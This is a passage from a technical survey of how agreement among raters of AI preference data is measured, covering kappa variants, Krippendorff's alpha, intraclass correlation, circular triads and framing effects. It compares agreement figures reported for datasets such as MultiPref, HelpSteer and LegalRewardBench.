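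In a preference comparison, the names "A" and "B" are arbitrary, unlike pass/fail labels, which have a fixed meaning. An analyst could just as well toss a coin to name the two responses each time. Each rater would then choose A about half the time, so chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 2*P*ₒ − 1, or 0.40, for both rows of the table. Both calculations are legitimate, but random naming tests whether raters agree on which response is better, while naming by model tests whether they agree on anything beyond a general preference for the stronger model. A kappa for preference data means little unless the paper reports which naming method it used.

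Labelling responses by their position on the screen is a mistake if raters see them in different orders. Suppose two raters prefer the same response with probability *a*, and each sees the responses in an independently random order. Half the time they see the same order, and their position labels match with probability *a*. The other half they see opposite orders, and the labels match with probability 1 − *a*. The labels therefore match ½*a* + ½(1 − *a*) = 50% of the time whatever *a* is, so even raters who always agree appear to agree only at chance level.

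Something similar happened in *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which compared people reading AI responses with people hearing them. Chance-corrected agreement on their choices was 0.03 for text and 0.01 for speech. According to the paper, the order of presentation varied, so raters who preferred the same response could receive opposite labels. The same people's numerical ratings, which stayed attached to the response, gave 0.23 for text and 0.32 for speech on the same kind of scale.

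### More raters and more options

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per comparison. If *n* raters judge a comparison and *n_j* of them choose option *j*, the agreement on that comparison is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_j^2 - n}{n(n-1)}$$

which is just the share of matching raters again: for a two-to-one split it gives (4 + 1 − 3)/6, or 1/3. Averaging over comparisons gives *P*ₒ, and *P*ₑ is the sum of the squared overall frequencies of the options. If three raters are unanimous on half of the comparisons and split on the rest, and each option gets half the choices, pairwise agreement is 67%, so Fleiss' kappa is 0.33. The majority score for the same data is 83%. (These are the three figures at the top of this section.)

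Fleiss' kappa treats every disagreement alike, which wastes information when raters can say "tie" or give a strength. A rater who says "tie" where another says A is closer to agreement than one who says B. Weighted kappa gives each kind of disagreement a cost *w* and compares the average observed cost with the average cost expected by chance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{jk}\,o_{jk}}{\sum w_{jk}\,e_{jk}}$$

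where *o_jk* is the observed share of comparisons on which one rater says *j* and the other *k*, and *e_jk* is the share expected by chance. A common choice of cost is the number of steps between the two answers on the scale, so A against "tie" costs 1 and A against B costs 2.

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, one minus observed disagreement over expected disagreement. It calculates expected disagreement by drawing pairs of labels without replacement from all raters' pooled labels. It can therefore handle missing judgements and different numbers of raters on different comparisons, which most large preference datasets have. Nominal alpha counts every disagreement equally, and on the two sets of 100 comparisons above it is almost identical to kappa (0.40 and −0.06). Ordinal alpha gives a disagreement more weight the more labels there are between the two answers, so the analyst doesn't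 have to decide how far "slightly better" is from "much better".

The choice of statistic matters, as two invented sets of 100 comparisons illustrate. In both sets, two raters agree on 70 comparisons, and each rater says A 50 times, "tie" 25 times and B 25 times. In the first set, all 30 disagreements involve a tie (20 between A and "tie", 10 between "tie" and B). In the second, all 30 are between A and B.

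| Measure | Disagreements all involve a tie | Disagreements all A against B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Observed agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Weighted kappa, cost by steps | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Ordinal alpha | 0.76 | 0.17 |

The right-hand column is much worse for training a reward model, because the raters favour opposite responses on 30% of the comparisons, whereas in the left-hand column one of them has no preference. Researchers can avoid the question by recording only which side a rater favours, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did for its repeated judgements, but they then have to decide how to treat ratings in the middle of the scale.

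### When nearly everyone gives the same answer

Kappa is unreliable when one answer dominates, because chance agreement is then close to 100% and raters can barely exceed it. Two 2026 audits of annotation show how severe this problem can be.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests whether AI assistants can identify when a user's stored preference applies. Two annotators checked 200 of its items. When judging whether the two situations in each item were properly matched, one accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199, so they agreed on 99.5% of items. Because one annotator accepted everything, chance agreement was also 99.5%, and kappa was 0. When judging whether each of 400 requests was natural and answerable, they accepted 397 and 394, and they rejected none of the same requests. Agreement was 97.75%, chance agreement was 97.77%, and kappa was −0.010. On another question both accepted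 everything, and kappa was undefined because its formula divides zero by zero.

On the main question, whether the stored preference applied in each situation, both answers were common, and these two annotators reached 99.25% agreement and a kappa of 0.985, so it would be wrong to call them unreliable. Lu and colleagues conclude only that agreement on the common answer does not establish agreement on the exceptions. There were too few exceptions to test agreement on them.

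The same arithmetic applies to the other audit, although its annotators were four AI models. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026), the models labelled 1,139 answers to legal questions. They agreed 94.2% of the time on whether an answer was correct, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.771, and 84.3% of the time on whether the source passages supported it, with a kappa of only 0.379. Chance agreement was 74.7% for both judgements, and the labels were lopsided, with 86% of answers counted as fully supported. At that level of chance agreement, each percentage point of lost agreement lowers kappa by about 0.04 (0.01 divided by 0.253), compared with 0.02 when chance agreement is 50%. The ten-point gap in raw agreement therefore became a gap of 0.39 in kappa.

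When most answers fall in one category, raw agreement can be high even if the raters are careless, and kappa can be low even if they are careful. Reporting both, along with how often raters gave each answer, takes one line and lets readers see whether this imbalance may have raised agreement or lowered kappa.

### How many raters are enough

When raters give scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation. Scores vary for three reasons: some responses are better than others (variance *S*), some raters are more generous than others (*R*), and there is a remainder (*E*) that mixes individual taste for particular responses with passing whims. The correlation for a single rater is the share of the variance that comes from the responses:

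$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{S}{S + R + E}$$

Broukhim and colleagues asked 94 people to rate responses to 100 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100, with about nine people rating each response. The correlation for a single text rater was 0.241, so about a quarter of the variation in ratings reflected differences between responses. The correlation for a single speech rater was 0.312, but the difference was not statistically significant in permutation tests.

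Averaging over *k* raters leaves *S* unchanged and divides *R* + *E* by *k*. Rearranging gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average, ρ_k, from the reliability of one rater, ρ₁:

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho_1}{1 + (k-1)\rho_1}$$

With ρ₁ = 0.241 and the study's average of 8.9 text raters per response, this is 2.145/2.904, or 0.74, which is the figure Broukhim and colleagues report for the group. (The match isn't independent evidence, since they estimated both from the same variances.) The formula also runs backwards. To reach a target reliability ρ*, a project needs

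$$k = \frac{\rho^*\,(1-\rho_1)}{\rho_1\,(1-\rho^*)}$$

raters, rounded up:

| Target reliability of the average | Text raters needed | Speech raters needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.90 | 29 | 20 |

The guideline that Broukhim and colleagues follow calls a reliability of 0.50 moderate and 0.75 good. The 95% interval for a single text rater's reliability is 0.170 to 0.299, so reaching 0.75 might take anywhere from 8 to 15 raters. Most preference datasets have one rater per comparison.

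The table may not apply directly to choices between two responses. A rater who adds ten points to everything lowers the correlation but still picks the same winner, so the correlation can understate how reliable raters' choices are. The number of raters needed also varies between prompts. Broukhim and colleagues had AI models rate the same responses and grouped the prompts by how far apart the AI ratings were. Where the gap was widest, a single person's rating picked the same winner as the full human panel on 76–78% of prompts. Where it was narrowest, the figure was 49–52%, about chance. They suggest two raters for the wide-gap prompts and three for the rest.

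A reliable average is little evidence that raters want the same thing. In the coffee example, 70% of raters choose response A, so a panel of three picks A by majority 78% of the time and a panel of nine 90% of the time. But A is still the wrong answer for someone with high blood pressure. Two groups can also each be reliable and still favour different responses, as the text and speech raters in this study often did.

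### Consistency within one rater

Test–retest agreement requires a second session. In 1940, Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to check a rater's consistency within a single session. Their method uses circular triads, in which a rater prefers response X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so no ranking fits all three choices.

If a rater compares every pair among *n* items, we can count the circular triads without looking for them. In any triad that isn't circular, exactly one item beats both of the others. So counting, for each item, the pairs of items that it beats gives the number of triads that are not circular, and the rest are:

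$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

where *s_i* is the number of comparisons that item *i* won. The coefficient of consistence compares *T* with the largest number possible:

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}}, \qquad T_{\max} = \frac{n(n^2-1)}{24}\ (n\text{ odd}) \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{n(n^2-4)}{24}\ (n\text{ even})$$

In one of their examples, a dog chose between six foods. The R Documentation page *circular* reproduces the data. Meat and chocolate won four comparisons each, biscuit, pear and cheese won two each, and apple won one. Counting the pairs of foods that each food beat gives 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 15 triads that are not circular, so 5 of the 20 possible triads are circular. The maximum for six items is 8, so the coefficient is 1 − 5/8 = 0.375.

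The dog's 5 circular triads out of 20 are no better than chance, since a quarter of triads are circular on average when every choice is a coin toss. But the count is misleading, because one odd choice creates four of the five. The dog preferred meat to everything except apple, and apple to nothing except meat, so meat beats each of the other four foods, each of them beats apple, and apple beats meat. Reversing the choice of apple over meat would raise the coefficient to 0.875. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, complained that Kendall and Babington Smith had given only simplicity and convenience as reasons for counting triads. Slater preferred to count the fewest choices that one would have to reverse to leave a consistent ranking, which for the dog is 2 out of 15.

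Random choices also look more consistent when there are few responses to compare. With three responses and no ties allowed, they are transitive 75% of the time. For this reason, Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, considers transitivity unsuitable as a test of consistency when raters must choose one response. If ties are allowed, only 13 of the 27 possible sets of answers (48%) are transitive, so transitivity is better evidence that a rater chose carefully.

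The Bradley–Terry model also predicts a few cycles. A Bradley–Terry rater produces a cycle about 13% of the time for three responses whose scores are one point apart (say 0, 1 and 2), and 3% of the time for responses two points apart. Because odds multiply in the model, the two possible directions, X over Y over Z over X and its reverse, are equally likely. So if a rater repeatedly produces cycles in the same direction, the cause isn't the noise the model assumes.

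The rater may instead be changing criteria. Amidei gives the case of an annotator who prefers sentence A to B and B to C for their grammar, then prefers C to A because C is more fluent. Amidei does not regard this as instability in the annotator, and advises against the method when the criterion is as broad as "overall quality", as it is in most preference data.

A rater can even produce a cycle with a fixed rule. *ELSPR* (2025) imagines judging responses on rigor, vividness and richness and preferring whichever wins on at least two of them. Suppose the responses rank as follows:

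| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rigor | X | Y | Z |
| Vividness | Y | Z | X |
| Richness | Z | X | Y |

Suppose X beats Y on rigor and richness, Y beats Z on rigor and vividness, and Z beats X on vividness and richness. A rater who picks the response that wins on more criteria will have cyclic preferences without being careless, and would make the same three choices next week. *ELSPR* also describes cycles that arise because the responses are too similar for the judge to tell apart. A retest distinguishes the two kinds, since cycles from near-ties should mostly disappear or reverse, while cycles from conflicting criteria should return.

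A judge can have a perfect coefficient of consistence and still rank the same items differently from one session to the next. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) applied the coefficient to AI judges in *Can LLMs Rank?* and point out that consistency within a session and stability between sessions are independent. They give the example of a judge who shuffles the items at random each session and answers every comparison according to that order. This judge would score 1 every time but produce a new ranking each session. A human rater could similarly change rankings by reading "helpful" as "informative" on Monday and "supportive" on Thursday.

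Researchers can seldom use the method on preference data because it needs at least three responses to the same prompt, and most datasets offer two. OpenAI's contractors judged up to nine responses to a prompt, but they ranked them, and pairs taken from a ranking cannot contain a cycle. Where raters have compared only some of the pairs, Pokharel and colleagues recommend taking the share of circular triads among complete triads and scaling it up, which works if the missing pairs are missing at random.

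Kendall and Babington Smith also proposed a coefficient of agreement between raters, *u*. If *m* raters each compare every pair, *u* is twice the average pairwise agreement minus one, so a pool with 58% agreement has a *u* of 0.16. This equals kappa when responses are randomly named. It is 0 when raters choose at random and 1 when they are unanimous. With more than two raters, the minimum is above −1, because three people choosing between two options cannot all disagree. According to RDocumentation, the minimum is −1/*m* for an odd number of raters and −1/(*m* − 1) for an even number.

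### Stability across descriptions

To measure whether a description changes a choice, researchers can show each rater one description and compare groups, or show each rater both. Suppose one group sees a response labelled "written by an AI" and another sees the same response labelled "written by an expert". If 30% of the first group and 60% of the second choose it over a rival, the label clearly matters, but these percentages do not show exactly how many people would choose differently under the other label.

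Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-preference analysis with framing effects*, show what such data can establish when each person chooses only once. They treat the label as a frame, in Salant and Rubinstein's sense, and assume that it never pushes anyone the wrong way: no rater would choose the response under the unfavourable label and reject it under the favourable one. This assumption is frame monotonicity. Anyone who chooses the response despite the unfavourable label would then choose it under either, and anyone who rejects it despite the favourable label would reject it under either. If the researchers assigned labels at random, the two groups are alike on average, so

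- 30% of raters choose the response regardless of the label,
- 40% (100% − 60%) reject it regardless, and
- the remaining 30% follow the label.

Among the 70% who don't follow the label, about 43% (30/70) prefer the response. We can calculate this without identifying any of them. Goldin and Reck give an example with the same structure. If 40% of customers share their data when they have to opt in and 65% share it when they have to opt out, then 40% always share, 35% never share, and 25% follow the default.

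Without monotonicity, a 30-point shift is consistent with a label that affects anywhere from 30% to 90% of raters. Let *d* be the share of raters who go against the label, perhaps because they distrust experts. Then 30% − *d* always choose the response, 40% − *d* always reject it, and 30% + *d* follow the label. None of these shares can be negative, so *d* can be at most 30%. At that maximum, nobody always chooses the response, 10% always reject it, and the label determines the choice of the other 90%.

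The method also requires random assignment. It treats a choice that stays the same under both labels as a true preference, which fails if another bias, such as a liking for long answers, affects the choice under both. The label must also be irrelevant to which response is better. Goldin and Reck say that someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect. A rater who trusts an expert on a medical claim the rater can't check is not showing one either.

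Noise breaks the method in a less obvious way. If every rater wavers, choosing the response with probability 0.3 under the unfavourable label and 0.6 under the favourable one, the group shares are again 30% and 60%. But 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, would by chance choose it only under the unfavourable label. Monotonicity then fails although no one distrusts experts, and the division into 30, 40 and 30 does not describe the raters, since all of them waver.

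Goldin and Reck show that under their assumptions the share of the whole population that prefers the response lies between 30% and 60%, and that narrowing this range requires knowing how raters who follow the label differ from everyone else. They may differ a lot. People with weak preferences have less reason to resist a label, and in data on workplace pensions Goldin and Reck found that employees who were sensitive to the default were more likely to want to enrol. This is a practical problem for reward models, because leaving out the followers makes the preference data cleaner but also changes whose preferences the model learns.

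Showing each rater both labels reveals who switches, but the switching rate can misstate the label's effect. Goldin and Reck cite evidence that seeing one frame can change how people respond to the other. A rater who notices that only the label has changed may also repeat the earlier choice to appear consistent. And some raters would switch even if the label stayed the same. If 35% switch between labels and 20% switch when they see the same label twice, the label accounts for about 15 percentage points of the switching. A within-rater design therefore needs a control group that sees the same label both times.

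### Intervals and blind spots

Agreement statistics are often less precise than they look. For 100 comparisons with 70% agreement, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 61% to 79% for the agreement rate and about 0.21 to 0.58 for the kappa of 0.39. Estimating 70% agreement to within five points takes about 320 comparisons, each judged at least twice.

For the more complicated measures, researchers use the bootstrap. They draw comparisons from the dataset at random, with replacement, until they have as many as they started with, and recompute the statistic on the new sample. They repeat this a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Lu and colleagues drew whole items rather than single judgements, because their annotators judged two situations for each item and the two answers may be related. With 5,000 repeats, their interval for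 the kappa of 0.985 was 0.965 to 1.

Broukhim and colleagues resampled the responses to the prompts but kept the same raters. Their interval therefore shows how much the reliability might change with other responses, but not with other raters, which usually matters more for a question about raters. To cover both, a study should resample raters as well as responses, though even that won't help much with only a handful of raters.

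No interval covers a bias that all the raters share. Broukhim and colleagues found that longer responses got higher ratings in both text and speech, and to the extent that raters have this habit in common, it *raises* their reliability. Each of the measures can also look reassuring for reasons of its own:

| Measure | A misleading result |
| --- | --- |
| Pairwise agreement | 90% between two raters who each pick the same model's response 95% of the time without reading |
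| Kappa or alpha | Close to 1 when every rater just picks the longer response |
| Reliability of an average | 0.90 for 29 raters whose individual reliability is 0.24 |
| Coefficient of consistence | 1 for a rater who uses one criterion today and another tomorrow |
| Test–retest agreement | 100% for raters who remember their earlier answers |
| Shift between two labels | Zero when 20% of raters follow the label and 20% go against it |

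## Agreement observed in preference datasets

In 2020 OpenAI trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons and with the hired labellers on 77%. In 2022 Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers who compared its chat responses.

These rates are higher for summaries than for chat responses, but the difference may have come from the raters and their instructions. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024) collected new labels for both kinds of text with a single procedure. Two crowdworkers who had passed a qualification exam judged each comparison, and they could call the responses equal. They agreed on 69% of the summary comparisons and 70.1% of the chat comparisons, though the chat comparisons came only from the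 helpfulness part of Anthropic's data.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The same set of labels can give very different agreement figures, depending on the measure. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), three experts with at least a master's degree compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports written by AI. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.428.

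Raw agreement also depends on whether raters can declare a tie. *ResponseRank* reports that 26% of labels in MultiPref are ties. Raters who called ties that often and otherwise chose at random would agree 34% of the time (0.26² + 2 × 0.37²), compared with 50% if ties were not allowed. A raw agreement of 60% would therefore give a kappa of 0.39 with ties and 0.20 without.

Filtering can change the figures even more. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 pairs. This measure weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers. Three to five raters judged each pair on a six-point scale without a tie option. The researchers then kept the three ratings closest together, and dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart.

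If five raters chose between two responses by tossing coins, at least three would always agree, so keeping only the three closest labels would give a kappa of 1. The effect is weaker on a six-point scale, and Wang and colleagues also credit careful recruitment and quality control, but we can't tell from their figure how much each contributed. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset from the same series, the kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the researchers and their vendor discarded about half of all annotations.

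*LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports about 80% raw agreement on which of two legal answers is better. The raters had a rubric and a reference answer, so the task was closer to marking an exam than to stating a preference. The figure comes from a blind check of about 67 pairs (5% of 1,331), so the 95% interval runs from roughly 70% to 90%.

| Study | Data | Labels behind the figure | Measure | Result |
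| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bansal and colleagues | Reddit summaries | Two crowdworkers, ties allowed | Raw agreement | 69% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Anthropic's helpfulness data | Two crowdworkers, ties allowed | Raw agreement | 70.1% |
| Lv and colleagues | Research reports | Three experts, no ties | Fleiss' kappa | 0.428 |
| *LegalRewardBench* | Legal answers | Blind check with rubric and reference answer | Raw agreement | About 80% |
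| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness ratings | Before filtering | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.465 |
| *HelpSteer2* | Helpfulness ratings | After filtering | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.706 |
| Wang and colleagues | General, science, code and multilingual prompts | Three closest ratings, most divided pairs dropped | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.890 |

### Divided pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

*Diverging Preferences* uses individual raters' labels, which had previously been released only in aggregate, from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It also restores the HelpSteer2 pairs that the dataset's creators had removed because raters disagreed too much.

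In MultiPref, four raters compared each pair of responses and could declare a tie or say that one response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers calculated preferences from these scores, treating a one-point difference as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

A pair is diverging if raters preferred opposite responses and at least one of those preferences was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who significantly preferred it. Quadratic weighted kappa across all pairs was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

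HelpSteer2 ratings may overstate how much raters agree on which response is better. A rater who gives both responses a 4 expresses no preference and so cannot disagree with another rater's preference, but might have chosen one response if asked to compare them.

The share of divided pairs also grows with the number of raters. If 77% of people would choose response A, two raters will disagree 35% of the time, four raters will fail to be unanimous 65% of the time, and ten raters 93% of the time. So the 39% for MultiPref is not the chance that two people disagree.

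### Ten causes of disagreement

The researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent reasons for disagreement into ten causes. Three of them then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to check the scheme. Their results, with examples drawn mostly from the two datasets, were as follows:

| Cause | What divides raters | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
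| Underspecified task | Whether "pretend you are a PostgreSQL server" calls for an introduction or a command line | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
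| Refusal for safety | Whether to advise on physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Which way of rejecting a loaded question is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Invented facts or other faults in a response | 14% | 24% |

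The percentages in each column add up to more than 160 because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Underspecified tasks and complexity are the causes that most obviously involve raters assuming different contexts. Length may often involve this too, since a rater who pictures a hurried reader will want a shorter answer.

The coders did not always agree on why the raters had disagreed. For example, one coder might have attributed a disagreement to length and another to format. When only identical sets of causes counted as agreement, their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, calculated with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively.

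### Is most disagreement a matter of taste?

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreement comes from "individual predilections" rather than annotator error, since factors such as complexity, verbosity or underspecified prompts influence more than 75% of cases. However, the "errors" row counts faults in the AI responses, which a rater may have missed by mistake or noticed and forgiven as a matter of preference. The 14% and 24% are therefore the shares of divided pairs in which a missed fault could explain the split, counting only faults the coders spotted. The samples are also small. Even with 100 pairs, a measured 14% is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 22%, and 24% with about 17% to 33%.

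The scheme has no category for disagreements caused by a rater who skimmed, misread the prompt or clicked at random. Almost any two responses differ in length or format, so a coder can usually attribute a disagreement to taste even when taste played no part. Interpreting these percentages requires knowing how often pairs with unanimous raters differ in the same ways. If large differences in length are just as common in those pairs, length doesn't explain much of the disagreement.

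*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used an AI model to classify the reasons raters gave for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, not counting length. Yet the coders for *Diverging Preferences* attributed the disagreement to format in 32% of the HelpSteer2 pairs that divided raters, and to aesthetic taste in 22%. The instructions had told raters to focus on substance, so they may have ignored style or just avoided mentioning it. Style may also matter more on divided pairs than on others. It is hard to tell which of these explains the difference, but neither the raters' reasons nor the coders' can be taken at face value.

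Asking raters about one quality at a time gives better evidence that their disagreements reflect taste. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had seven people judge 23 pairs of responses, most of which had divided AI judges. Two raters preferred the same response 62.1% of the time, but they agreed 92.3% of the time on which response had more of a particular attribute. Raters therefore seem to see the same differences between two responses but weigh them differently.

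This study included only 55 attribute questions. Its much larger companion study of AI judges suggests that raters who prefer different responses may agree less about errors than about other attributes. When two AI judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of attribute questions on average, but on only 66% of those about the correctness of the final answer and 64% of those about factual accuracy. If people behave similarly, much of their disagreement over faulty responses is about whether the responses contain a fault.

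The evidence indicates that most pairs on which raters disagree contain no obvious error. The remaining explanations for disagreement are taste, assumed context and inattention, which a single round of labels can't separate.

### When raters agree and when they split

Raters agree more when one response is clearly better. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, had two AI models judge each pair ten times and compared their consistency with agreement between human raters. People agreed on 66% of pairs where the AI judges gave their most common answer less than 70% of the time, and on 79% of pairs where they gave it more than 90% of the time. People therefore still disagreed on about one in five of the pairs that the AI judges rated most consistently.

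Pair selection has a large effect on any reported agreement rate. Lv and colleagues generated several reports for each question, removed those with evident factual errors, and gave their experts only the two best. They chose close pairs because these are more useful for training, so their 71.4% agreement rate comes from unusually hard comparisons.

Raters also agree more on narrow questions. The student raters in *RMB* agreed 70% of the time on helpfulness and 86% on harmlessness. The two annotators who checked *PairPref* almost always agreed on whether a user's stored preference applied to a situation. They accepted exactly the same set of candidate replies in only 62% of situations, partly because disagreeing about any one reply counted as a mismatch.

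The high figure for harmlessness applies to prompts that users wrote to provoke harmful answers. In ordinary conversations, the responses often don't differ in harmlessness. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, asked people to chat with two models at once and then choose between them on several criteria. Participants declared a tie on "trust, ethics and safety" 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Raters also agree less when both responses are safe and differ only in how they decline, which is why pairs of differing refusals account for a fifth of the divided pairs in MultiPref.

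Agreement varies only modestly by subject. Lv and colleagues report a kappa of 0.503 for law, 0.476 for science and technology, 0.371 for daily life and 0.348 for the arts. If raters chose the two positions about equally often, these correspond to raw agreement of about 75%, 74%, 69% and 67%, a gap of about eight percentage points between law and the arts.

Creative and open-ended requests produce some of the most divided pairs. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgements for each of 500 pairs of responses to such requests. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs they spread almost evenly across all the options, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other.

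With 25 raters, a measured 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, which is precise enough to tell an even split from a 90% majority. Raters may divide evenly because they have different tastes, or because the two responses are too similar for them to prefer one. Jiang and colleagues also found that AI models tend to answer open-ended requests in very similar ways. When asked for a metaphor about time, for example, 25 models mostly wrote that time is a river, and some wrote that it is a weaver.

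### Differences between groups of raters

The datasets offer little evidence that experts agree with each other more than the public does. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, hardly more than the 69% to 70% for Bansal and colleagues' crowdworkers. This comparison is rough because the experts had harder pairs and the crowdworkers could call ties. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024), human annotators' labels matched those of domain experts about 70% of the time. This doesn't necessarily reflect poorly on the annotators, since the experts might not have matched each other much more often.

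MultiPref could answer the question better because two of the four raters on each pair of responses were experts. If experts share a standard that crowdworkers lack, the two experts should agree often, and an expert and a crowdworker less often. If the two groups differ no more than individuals within each group do, any two raters should agree about equally often. The 39% figure for diverging pairs combines all four raters' judgements, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

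Raters' age seems to affect their preferences more than other demographic differences do. Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and ranked 28 models by these people's choices. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second and tenth in the same age groups.

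These shifts may overstate how much tastes differ. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in preferences can move a model several places. Participants also chose their own topics. If younger people asked for different things, they could favour a different model even if every age group would judge the same pair of responses alike.

*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses a more direct measure, the probability that two groups of raters prefer opposite models. It describes the differences between groups on LMArena, a public site where users vote between anonymous models, as substantial. But a reversal counts even when both groups are split almost evenly, so some reversals are probably due to chance.

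*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports the largest cross-country evidence, from the survey behind the Community Alignment dataset. Researchers showed everyday prompts, each with four possible responses, to 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They generated three of the four responses with AI and curated them by hand so that two reflected opposing values and one was balanced. In every country, participants' choices ranged widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. Most people were near the middle. A rater's country is therefore a poor guide to their individual choices.

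Some of this range is probably noise. Each person saw 20 prompts, about 14 of which concerned these values, or roughly seven per scale. Someone who picked at random among the traditional, balanced and secular responses would typically land about 0.15 from the middle of a 0-to-1 scale. The researchers also chose the responses to bring out differences in values, so people would presumably differ less on ordinary pairs.

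The company that hires the raters may also affect their judgements. In HelpSteer3, raters from one vendor judged the general, science and code prompts, and most often called one response "better". Raters from another vendor judged the multilingual prompts and more often gave hedged answers, so their average ratings clustered around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first vendor may have trained its raters to be decisive, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer in quality. Neither vendor's raters judged the other's prompts, so the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

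### What the datasets leave out

Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset (169,352 comparisons) and PRISM (27,172) had only one person judge each prompt, so neither can show whether raters disagree. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which required several labels per pair, reports that many open datasets have diverse raters who each judge a different set of responses. The agreement figures in this section come from the minority of datasets with repeated judgements, which may not be typical.

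When several raters label the same pair, developers often remove the pairs on which they disagree. Wang and colleagues explain that a large disagreement suggests that the task was too subjective or that raters missed something important. The filter does not distinguish between these two problems. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* likewise tested models only on pairs where participants thought one response was much better. This makes the test more reliable but leaves out the slighter preferences that raters often have.

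Agreement also depends on which responses raters are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports that when researchers sampled four responses from a model in the usual way, 60% to 80% of the sets contained no response that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised security. Two people with opposite views about religion might agree on every pair drawn from such sets. High agreement in a dataset of these responses may just mean that the responses didn't differ in ways the raters would disagree about.

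A reward model's accuracy can exceed the agreement rate between raters when the model is scored against their majority vote. Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4% agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, and conclude that a model with 65.7% accuracy has closed most of the gap. But that model has to predict the majority vote of three experts, which is usually steadier than one expert's choice. If every pair were equally hard, each expert would pick the more popular response about 83% of the time, and the majority of three would pick it 92% of the time. A perfect model would then score 92%. The ceiling falls to 71.4% only in the opposite extreme, where experts are unanimous on 43% of pairs and choose at random on the rest. The real ceiling is presumably somewhere in between, so the model may have much more room to improve than the agreement rate suggests.

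## Experiments that tell raters who is asking and why

Telling raters who is asking should remove only the disagreement that comes from picturing different askers. Malaviya and colleagues tested this with human raters and ordinary prompts.

The researchers started with 3,580 prompts from five collections used to compare AI models. GPT-4o labelled what each prompt left open, and could give a prompt several labels. It called 76% open-ended, 19% subjective, 18% incomplete and 2% ambiguous. The 76% figure overstates how often prompts lack needed context, because a request to summarise recent work on mRNA counts as open-ended even though one good summary would suit most people. For a stricter count, the researchers asked three AI models whether they would need more context to give a useful answer. All three answered yes for 1,881 prompts (53%), and the experiments drew on these.

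### Context as an invented interview

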